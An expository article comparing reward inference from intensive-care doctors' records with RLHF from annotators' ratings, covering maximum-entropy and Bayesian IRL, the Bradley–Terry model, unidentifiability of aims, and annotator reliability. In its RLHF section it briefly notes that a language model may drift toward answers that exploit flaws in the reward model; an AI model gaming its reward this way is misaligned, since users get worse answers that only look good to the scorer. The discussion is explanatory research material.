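# Learning from fallible clinicians and fallible annotators: what medical reward inference can teach about learning human values

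## What does each learner see, and what is it trying to infer?

Reward inference is a part of machine learning in which a program works out what people are trying to achieve from what they do or which options they prefer. The program represents that aim as a reward function, which gives situations or actions a numerical score. It can then search for behaviour that scores well. The approach suits tasks whose goal people recognise when they see it but cannot easily write down.

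Medical researchers apply the idea to hospital records to recover the goals behind doctors' treatment decisions. AI developers apply it to people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, and most chat models have been trained this way in some form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists human-preference data among the data used in the later stages of training.

A program in a hospital learns from clinicians' recorded decisions, while one at an AI company learns from annotators, who compare or score a model's outputs. Clinicians and annotators both make mistakes and disagree with their colleagues. Neither group states the aim in full, so the program has to infer it from their choices.

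### A patient on a ventilator

Some patients in intensive care cannot breathe unaided. A machine pushes air into their lungs through a tube in the windpipe, and a sedative keeps them calm. Doctors want to take the tube out (extubation) as soon as that is safe. Waiting too long makes the stay more expensive, but removing the tube too early can cause complications, and the doctors may have to put it back.

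Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, describes a case like this in four terms. The state is the patient's condition at a given moment, including heart rate, oxygen level and whether the ventilator is on. An action is something the doctor can do next, such as raising the sedative dose. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the reward function measures how good each state or action is.

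Normally a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer finds a policy that achieves high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions a teacher took in them, and looks for a reward function that would explain those actions.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, explain why asking doctors about their goals is not enough. An intensive-care doctor who gives a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, will say that the goal is higher blood pressure. The doctor is also keeping the dose low to avoid harm from the drug, but may not think to mention it. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also distinguish IRL from plain imitation. A program that imitates doctors learns the rule "pressure low, give the drug", but one that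 also has the goal stands a better chance in situations that the records do not contain.

### From records to reward weights

The trouble with working backwards is that too many reward functions fit. If every state scores zero, then any treatment at all is optimal, including the one on record. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered what became a standard way to choose among the candidates. They developed it on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but the steps carry over to a hospital:

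1. Describe each recorded course of treatment by a few totals, called features: hours on the ventilator, say, or the number of times the tube went back in. Average these totals over all the records.
2. Give each feature a weight. The reward of a course is each total times its weight, added up.
3. Turn rewards into probabilities. The probability of a course is exp(reward of the course) divided by Z, where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over every possible course. Courses with equal reward are then equally likely, and a higher reward makes a course exponentially more likely.
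4. Work out the average feature totals that these probabilities predict, and subtract them from the averages in the records. Where the records show more of a feature than the model predicts, raise its weight. Where they show less, lower it.
5. Repeat until the predicted and recorded averages agree.

The name comes from step 3. Many probability distributions would reproduce the recorded averages. This one has the highest entropy, so it builds in no preference beyond what the averages require.

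For example, suppose there are only two courses of treatment, two days on the ventilator or four, and doctors chose the shorter one three times out of four. The recorded average is then 2.5 days. If the weight on each ventilator day is zero, the model treats both courses as equally likely and predicts an average of 3 days. Fitting the model to the records therefore lowers the weight, to about −0.55. The two-day course then has a reward 1.1 higher than the four-day course, and the model gives it a probability of 75%, as in the records.

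Real problems have far too many courses to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works in two passes. The first runs backwards from the end, adding up the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow each state. The second runs forwards to find the expected frequency of visits to each state under the model. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same formula and update, but its features can depend on actions as well as states.

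Two patients on the same dose may respond differently, whereas a driver who turns left usually ends up on the left-hand road. Ziebart and colleagues handle chance by multiplying in the probability of each change of state, an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. That is a strong assumption in intensive care, and the probabilities also have to be estimated from the same records.

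### What one study inferred about doctors

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer doctors' goals for patients on a ventilator. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or were not discharged successfully, and kept the 707 admissions in which doctors used the sedative propofol. They filled gaps in the measurements to get a reading every ten minutes.

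Thirteen features described the state, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and ventilator settings. The eight actions combined ventilator on or off with four levels of propofol. Yu and colleagues built the form of the reward by hand from extubation guidelines at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, leaving only seven weights for the program to find. The weights had to add up to 1, so equal weighting would give each about 0.14.

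| Weight | What it scores | Value inferred |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Breathing rate, heart rate and blood acidity within a safe range | 0.26 |
| C2 | Penalty for a sharp change in those signs | 0.06 |
| C3 | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Staying off it | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty for being off it while oxygen criteria are unmet | 0.08 |
| C6 | Another period on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C7 | Penalty for going back on it | 0.02 |

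They first tried an older method that, like the maximum-entropy one, matches average features, but it never converged. They attributed this to features such as length of stay, which depend on things like bed shortages and so could not separate expert from inexpert care. They then switched to Bayesian IRL, which scores candidate weights by how probable they make each recorded action. The program proposes a set of weights and estimates each action's long-run value under them, which is the total reward expected from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Doctors are modelled as choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(α × long-run value), where a higher α means they pick the best one more reliably. The program tends to keep weights that score higher, and it continues the search from the weights it keeps.

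Scoring actions one at a time can give different probabilities from scoring whole sequences of actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Their model scores whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the first choice evenly between the two starting roads, so the route that starts on its own road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

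Yu and colleagues tested the policy derived from the inferred weights on 141 admissions that the program had not used. The policy picked the doctors' actual action 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% when all seven weights were equal and between 14.1% and 23.5% for three sets of random weights.

Yu and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that doctors care most about stable vital signs and time on the ventilator. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that the inferred weights differ greatly from equal weights but lead to nearly the same policy. They suggest that the parts of the reward move together, because a failed extubation both disturbs the vital signs and adds hours on the ventilator. If so, the records cannot show which of the two the doctors cared about. Riachi and colleagues are also unimpressed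 by the 99.7% agreement on ventilator actions alone. Changes to the ventilator are rare, so a rule that never changed it would agree with the doctors at almost every ten-minute step.

Two details call for caution. First, Yu and colleagues describe C6 as a cost for each extra hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds the term, so a large C6 would reward keeping the patient on the ventilator. That may be a misprint, but C6 is the largest weight they found. Second, the policy agreed with doctors on sedation more often for patients who needed the tube more than once (63.4%) than for patients whose care Yu and colleagues classed as expert (44.5%).

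A learned reward can be tested by inspection as well as by agreement with past decisions. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, who studied the treatment of low blood pressure using data from 16,502 intensive-care patients, designed their reward so that a clinician could read it. Because doctors had said they think of a reading as acceptable or worrying, the program learned cut-off points that divide readings into ranges, and a score for each combination of ranges. A clinical expert then confirmed parts of the reward, including features he might have forgotten to list, and marked other parts as probable artefacts. Such inspection can catch a weight that makes no medical sense even when the policy matches the records.

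### Ratings of a chatbot's answers

Chat models learn from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human ratings, scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations, which are answers written by people. After that, they use people's comparisons between answers.

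An annotator sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the user asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other answer says it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advises checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. The data don't include the reason for that choice, which may have been the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

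Annotators are asked to compare answers rather than write good ones themselves because writing ideal replies at scale is too expensive and demands too much of people, according to Sun and van der Schaar (2025) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They add that people are often better at choosing between two texts than at writing one.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output an annotator would prefer. They usually replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number for a question and an answer. The higher one answer's number is relative to the other's, the higher the predicted probability that a person would choose it. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the annotators' actual choices.

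In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring ones. The target is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old ones, and τ sets how much that counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the scoring and are no better for the user. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy for this target determines the differences in reward between answers, which lets developers fit the policy straight to the comparisons.

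The four terms from the ventilator case apply here too. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the state, the next word or piece of a word as the action, and the language model as the policy. The reward function is unknown, as it is in the hospital, so they class both RLHF and DPO as forms of IRL.

### One formula for both

The likeness goes down to the equation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of evidence about people's aims all fit one model of how people choose. The model is noisy-rational choice (also known as Boltzmann rationality), and it says that people pick better options more often, with random slips:

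P(a) = exp(β × r(a)) / [sum of exp(β × r(b)) over all options b]

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option. When β is large, the person picks the best option nearly every time.

For maximum-entropy IRL, let the options be all possible courses of treatment and set β to 1. In Yu and colleagues' version the options are the eight actions, the long-run value of an action stands in for its reward, and β goes by the name α. For RLHF, let the options be two answers, A and B. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × r(A)) gives

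P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)])).

With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and which standard RLHF uses to train reward models. If two answers have equal reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1.1, the higher-reward answer has a 75% chance. These are the same figures as in the ventilation example above, because a choice between two courses is also a Bradley–Terry comparison.

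The formula also shows that neither learner can recover the absolute level or scale of the rewards from choices alone. Adding ten points to every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between rewards. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves them unchanged, so the learner cannot distinguish a careful teacher with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

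Jeon and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that people choose this way. The model is common in psychology and economics, and if all one knows about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, this formula assumes as little else as possible about their behaviour. The second reason supports using the formula as a default when one has no better account of people's mistakes, but it doesn't show that doctors or annotators actually make mistakes this way.

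Inferring a reward from a choice also requires knowing what the options were. An annotator chooses between two answers on a screen, but a doctor's alternatives are implicit, so the program assumes that the doctor could have followed any course and rejected all the others. Under that assumption, a demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than a single comparison does, but it is also riskier to learn from. If a patient stayed on the ventilator because the ward had no free bed, the program will infer that the doctor preferred longer ventilation.

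### Where the two set-ups differ

| | Clinical records | Chatbot ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher is doing | Treating a patient | Judging outputs for a learner's benefit |
| Where the data come from | Fixed records of past care | Outputs that developers can generate afresh |
| What the teacher chooses from | Many actions, over and over, with the alternatives unstated | Usually two complete answers, both in view |
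| What follows an action | The patient's condition changes, partly by chance | The program adds the word to the text, with certainty |
| Typical form of the reward | A few named features with weights | A network that outputs one number |

The second row matters in practice. A developer who doubts a reward model can have the language model write new answers and ask people about them. Researchers with a hospital database cannot ask what the doctor would have done for a slightly sicker patient, or try a doubtful treatment to see its effect.

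Few works draw the whole comparison between these fields, though several join them in part. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Singh and colleagues write that researchers in clinical decision support, preference learning and medical reinforcement learning have worked largely independently. They propose to treat a clinician who overrides a computer's recommendation as an annotator, because the clinician has seen one option, preferred another and acted on it. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, β rises with the clinician's estimated skill in the relevant area, so a heart-failure specialist's override changes the inferred reward more than a novice's. The proposal came out of work at a company, Altitude, and Singh and colleagues have yet to publish tests of its predictions.

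Other papers are narrower in scope. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses comparisons to learn a reward for intensive care from clinical notes, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines experts' ratings in safety tests of mental-health AI. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions earlier attempts to train medical language models on preferences. Its own experiments use a fixed scoring rule, but it acknowledges that human judgement may be needed for qualities such as clear communication and shared decision-making.

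## How can a learner tell a teacher's mistake from a teacher's aim?

Suppose 80% of teachers choose option A over option B. Under the noisy-rational formula, the odds of choosing A are exp(β × gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. Odds of 80 to 20 equal 4, so β × gap must be ln 4, or about 1.39. The choices determine only this product. The same split could come from careful teachers who barely prefer A (β = 5, gap 0.28) or careless teachers who strongly prefer it (β = 0.1, gap 13.9).

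If every teacher took equal care over every choice, a wrong β would hardly matter, because it would scale all the gaps by the same factor. But people make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones. When teachers split evenly between two treatments, the treatments may be equally good, or the case may be so hard that everyone is guessing.

The 80% has other possible explanations. Perhaps four teachers in five always want A and the fifth always wants B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a group whose members differ, and that the learner needs rankings of at least three answers. Or perhaps β and the gap are both negative, so that the teachers want B but usually pick A. The choices can't rule this out, however implausible it seems, because −1 × −1.39 is also 1.39.

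### Any aim can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

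Every reward function then belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know the person's whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in situations that never came up. More data therefore cannot help. They list several pairs that fit perfectly and that nobody would believe:

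- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it. The person wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. Every action is exactly what the person wanted, blunders included.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner picks the lowest. The person hates everything they do and always does it.

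The pair (−p, −R) also produces the same policy as the true pair (p, R). Here −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so the two minus signs cancel. For example, a skilled doctor who wants patients to recover leaves the same records as a doctor who wants to harm them and fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites, yet staying in is sensible under either. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which aim she has, but only if the observer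 already assumes something about how people think.

Even when the teacher's planner is known, IRL has a milder ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, however rich the data, behaviour determines the reward only up to "shaping", in which later deductions cancel the bonuses for being in a state. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policy in that environment, so confusing them does no harm there. Confusing R with −R can do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

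A learner that only predicts behaviour doesn't need to tell a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's aims. In a forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one of the two researchers points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, they are equally useful for prediction. But a system that acts on an inferred aim has to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour and imply different aims.

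### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying p to R. A program for the pair is therefore, with a few extra lines, a program for the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
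2. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so all three are close to as simple as possible.
3. A believable pair has to contain more. People who have just thought of a high number will offer more for goods, for example, and a full account of a person would have to give the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the mirror image is about as simple as the original.

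So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the believable one, and it cannot distinguish an aim from its opposite. The fourth step of the argument is the strongest. The third is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. The argument also assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the negative" are short, which is true of any language in normal use.

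Despite this result, people work out one another's aims every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One example is that failing to reach a goal does not show that the person wanted to fail. The designers of the programs in the ventilator study and in RLHF also make a normative assumption. They take β to be positive, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and this rules out the malevolent doctor.

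It doesn't resolve the case of a well-meaning doctor who is wrong. A doctor who keeps patients on the ventilator for four days when two would do may value caution highly or may fear complications too much, and β is positive in both cases.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that telling mistakes from aims is the central difficulty. Christiano considers working out what a person wants an unsolved problem even for a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Better prediction won't solve it, because a perfect model of a doctor reproduces the doctor's mistakes. To do better than the doctor, the learner needs a model of error, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to specify which parts of the behaviour to throw out. Ordinary training cannot supply this model because it rewards accurate prediction,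 which does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving across town but not designing a city, in which people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Adjusting a sedative seems closer to driving across town, while judging a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma seems closer to designing a city. Even so, the ventilator study, which had eight actions and seven weights, did not establish whether doctors cared about vital signs or about time on the ventilator.

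### Measuring how reliable a teacher is

If choices alone cannot separate β from the reward, a researcher can fix one of them independently. For example, the researcher can tell a person that A is worth exactly one point more than B, then ask them to choose between the two repeatedly. If the person picks A 80% of the time, β is 1.39, and the researcher can use that value for choices where the reward is unknown.

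*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of calibration on simulated people navigating a grid of coloured squares. The learner estimated each person's β from five responses to each of four known reward functions, then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward. When people were very error-prone, this method worked much better than the common practice of setting β to 1, and almost as well as knowing the true β.

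Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks an option worth one point less than the alternative, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 27% when β is set to 1, but only 0.7% when β is set to 5. At the higher setting, a single mistake therefore counts about forty times more heavily against the true reward function. Setting β too low makes the learner slower to settle on a reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring low when the right β is uncertain.

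They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who judged an experience by its most intense moment, although a learner that knew the actual bias usually did much better. It did not help with optimists, who overrate the chance of a good outcome. No reward function combined with random slips came close to reproducing strongly optimistic behaviour. A doctor who is too hopeful about early extubation makes this kind of mistake.

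A learner can also check one kind of evidence against another. In Ghosal and colleagues' user study, seven volunteers compared routes and also steered along them with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β separately for each kind of evidence improved what the learner inferred from the steering but made no difference for the comparisons, which people found easy. In simulation, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when people were unreliable. Hospital records consist of demonstrations that doctors gave under pressure, so it could be worth collecting comparisons that the same doctors make at leisure. Calibration is harder to arrange, because researchers cannot ask intensive-care doctors to pursue a made-up goal on real patients.

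*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a different second source. The robot asks its teacher to give new demonstrations while attending to features neglected in the earlier ones. The learner then assumes a high β for those features in the new demonstrations and a low β for the others, while keeping one reward function for both sets. This would suit the doctor who forgets to mention keeping a vasopressor dose low. The method assumes that people handle a feature well once they are asked to attend to it.

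*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes another approach, which needs no formula for teachers' mistakes. The researcher sets a limit on how far each teacher might be from the best possible policy, and the learner keeps only the reward functions under which every teacher stays within their limit. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

### Letting teachers check one another

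With many teachers, the learner can estimate each one's reliability from how much they agree with the others. Liu and colleagues describe RLHF models that give each annotator a separate β, and warn that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the reward. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating which answer is truly better, given how reliable each annotator seems, and estimating how reliable each annotator is, given which answers seem better. The language model then learns more from the labels that reliable annotators support.

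In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) let a teacher's reliability figure go below zero. A teacher who always picks the worse option is as informative as one who always picks the better option, once the learner reverses the answers. But negative reliability brings back the sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because reversing both the reward and the learner's trust in every teacher fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so that the first step of training follows the majority.

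In their simulations with three reliable teachers and one who reversed every preference, the learner found the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable teacher and three reversed ones, it never did. They also tested groups of ten with every mixture of reliable, random and reversed teachers. The learner succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, did about as well as chance when the two were equal in number, and settled on the opposite reward when reversed teachers outnumbered reliable ones. Relying on the majority is itself a normative assumption. It lets the learner identify a single reversed teacher, but if most teachers share a bias, the learner will treat the unbiased ones as unreliable.

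### Pruning doctors who depart from the consensus

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, applied majority rule to intensive care. They used records from the same Boston hospital as the ventilator study, for 2008 to 2019, covering 4,488 patients with low blood pressure (hypotension) and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each condition they sorted vital signs and laboratory results into 200 states. For hypotension the possible actions were a vasopressor, a dose of epinephrine, both or neither. For sepsis they were ventilation, steroids, antibiotics, drugs that act on the blood vessels, or no treatment. The method has five steps:

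1. Run maximum-entropy IRL on all the records. This gives every state a reward between −1 and 1, which stands for the doctors' consensus.
2. At each step of a patient's treatment, work out the reward to expect in the next state after the doctor's action. Subtract the reward to expect after the action that the consensus recommends.
3. Average these differences over the whole course of treatment and take the exponential. A score of 1 means that the doctor did as well as the recommendation throughout, and lower scores mean larger departures.
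4. Delete the lowest-scoring half of the courses.
5. Run IRL again on the rest.

The idea is that a course with a few recognisable mistakes probably contains others that the first round missed. Bovenzi and colleagues also tried keeping 20% or 80% of the courses and reported the same trends.

For hypotension, the rewards that changed after pruning often rose, and the lowest-ranked states looked sicker. Their average level of AST, an enzyme that damaged livers release into the blood, rose from 858 to 2,067 units per litre. For sepsis, rewards moved in both directions and varied a lot between rounds. The highest-ranked sepsis states had a calmer heart rate after pruning (86 beats a minute, down from 91). But patients in both the best and the worst sepsis states were apparently breathing almost pure oxygen. That is hard to believe of the healthiest patients and may point to a problem in the data.

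Bovenzi and colleagues then compared groups of patients. Pruning removed similar shares of each group, except that Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis lost more records than others. Its effects on reward were less even. Among hypotension patients, consensus treatment promised a larger gain for Black patients than for White patients, and for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. Single patients stood to gain more than married, divorced or widowed ones. In sepsis the changes in reward were larger overall but did not differ significantly between groups. (The paper's introduction places the group differences in sepsis, but its results and discussion place them in hypotension.)

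Their explanation is that sepsis has fairly clear treatment guidelines, while many intensive-care units have no protocol for hypotension, which leaves more room for bias. That is plausible, but the differences are tiny. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 349 of the hypotension patients were Black. The gains are also in units of the consensus reward, so they show that some groups' care was further from the consensus but cannot show that the consensus would have served those patients better.

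In the only check against an outside result, patients whose records the method deleted were not significantly more likely to die in hospital than the others (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is only one outcome, and suggest that future work look at length of stay or a return to normal vital signs. Until someone runs those tests, the evidence that pruning removes bad care is weak.

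The method should catch an isolated mistake, such as a tired doctor forgetting a drug that colleagues would have given. That course of treatment gets a low score because it differs from the colleagues' records, and it is left out of the data for the second round. But if nine doctors in ten start the drug an hour too late, the first round will treat the delay as the doctors' aim. The doctor who starts on time gets the lowest scores, so pruning deletes that doctor's patients first, and the second round's data may contain no examples of the better practice.

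Deleting half the records adds to the danger because, unless half of all care is poor, many of the deleted records show sound treatment that was unusual, perhaps because the patient was unusual. The score also measures effects only one step ahead, so a treatment that does some harm now for a later benefit can be scored as a mistake. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clear consensus and that a poor first model would delete the wrong records. They suggest using several random starting points and more rounds with smaller cuts. These changes would make the procedure more stable, but every round would still use the majority as its standard.

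Developers face a similar decision about which annotators to drop. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a filter based on whether annotators agree with themselves. They looked for similar requests that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

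Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more inconsistent half of annotators also gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency was not random error that averaging would remove. Unlike consensus pruning, this filter keeps a minority who consistently disagree with everyone else, but it also keeps anyone who is consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it produces a better reward model.

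### What annotators believe about the model

An annotator with the right aim can still give a misleading answer because of a false belief about the system in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car follows that preference but drives slightly unsteadily, it goes over the edge. The annotator never wanted a crash, but the learner sees only the preference for the cliff road.

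Dandekar and colleagues simulated annotators judging an agent that made some of its moves at random on a grid with cliffs. When the agent made no random moves, training on preferences from annotators who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when annotators believed that half its moves were random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.36 with annotators who knew this and −8.45 with annotators who expected none. Accurate beliefs gave the highest return at three of the four noise levels tested. The exception was an agent with 10% random moves, which did better when annotators expected none.

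They also proved that, in an idealised case without random slips, if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. When γ is 0.9, this limit is ten times the misjudgement.

To test whether real people behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting and crashing, and the rest no video. All of them then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video. The analysis covers only 138 of the 259 participants and only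 their highest-confidence answers, so this is modest evidence that people's beliefs affect their choices.

As an easy remedy, they propose showing annotators a sample of what the current model does before asking for preferences. The sample has to be representative because a flattering selection would bias the answers.

Doctors also make plans that other people have to carry out. A doctor may leave a breathing tube in overnight because too few staff are on duty to put it back if the patient struggles to breathe. If the records don't include staffing, the learner will mistake this for a preference for ventilation.

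### Constraints that look like preferences

A shortage can even reverse the inferred aim. In the earlier example, doctors chose between two and four days on the ventilator. Suppose they would always choose two, but for 60% of patients no bed is free outside intensive care, so those patients stay on the ventilator for four days. The records then show the shorter course only 40% of the time. To match this, maximum-entropy IRL sets the reward for the shorter course below that for the longer one by a difference of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Each extra ventilator day therefore gets a weight of about +0.20, which wrongly implies that doctors prefer to keep patients on ventilators longer.

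A record of which patients had a bed waiting fixes this. For a patient without one, the longer course was the only option, so the formula gives it a probability of exp(r) / exp(r) = 1 whatever r may be. The learner then infers nothing about doctors' preferences from those patients and can infer the true preference from the rest. Assuming that doctors make more mistakes would not fix the problem, because the formula still predicts that they choose the shorter course more than half the time as long as β is positive and that course has the higher reward.

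Bovenzi and colleagues name resource availability as one reason doctors treat similar patients differently. Consensus pruning could make the problem worse, because on a ward that is usually full, the patients who left on time are the exceptions, and theirs are the records that pruning might delete.

Fear of being sued works differently because it doesn't remove any options. A doctor who orders a scan that the patient hardly needs, as protection against a lawsuit, does prefer to order it. The learner correctly infers that preference but attributes the value of legal protection to the scan itself. Its policy would therefore keep ordering scans in a hospital without that legal risk. To avoid this, the reward function would need a separate term for legal risk, and the records would need cases where the risk varied while the medical need stayed the same.

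An annotator is constrained by the pair of answers on the screen and has to pick one even if both are dangerous. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, so the choice doesn't show whether the answers were both terrible or both excellent. If the less dangerous answer was also more polite, the reward model may learn to reward politeness instead of safety.

People sometimes have no preference between the two responses they are asked to compare. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the ratings reflected no real preference. They note that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add a "don't know" option.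 Developers could likewise give annotators buttons for "both are bad" and "no preference", but they would then need a different model of choice, because the standard Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for either answer.

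## What happens when the teacher and the learner see different things?

Hospital records tend to leave out staff numbers, free beds and other things a doctor may know. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey or seems confused, and may hear from a nurse that the patient had a bad night. A program that learns from the records has only what a monitor stored or somebody typed. If the doctor acted on something that wasn't recorded, a sound decision can look like a mistake.

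Annotators, by contrast, usually see less than the chatbot they are judging. They read its final answer but not the web pages, files and calculations behind it, so careless work can look sound.

### A fact missing from the file

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the hospital problem. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. Doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose the better treatment, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure.

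In the data, patients who look identical get B three times out of four. Under the noisy-rational formula with β = 1, odds of 3 to 1 mean that B's reward is higher than A's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Ordinary IRL therefore infers that B is better for everyone and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. A policy that maximizes this reward gives B to every patient, which is wrong for a quarter of them, even though the doctors made no mistakes.

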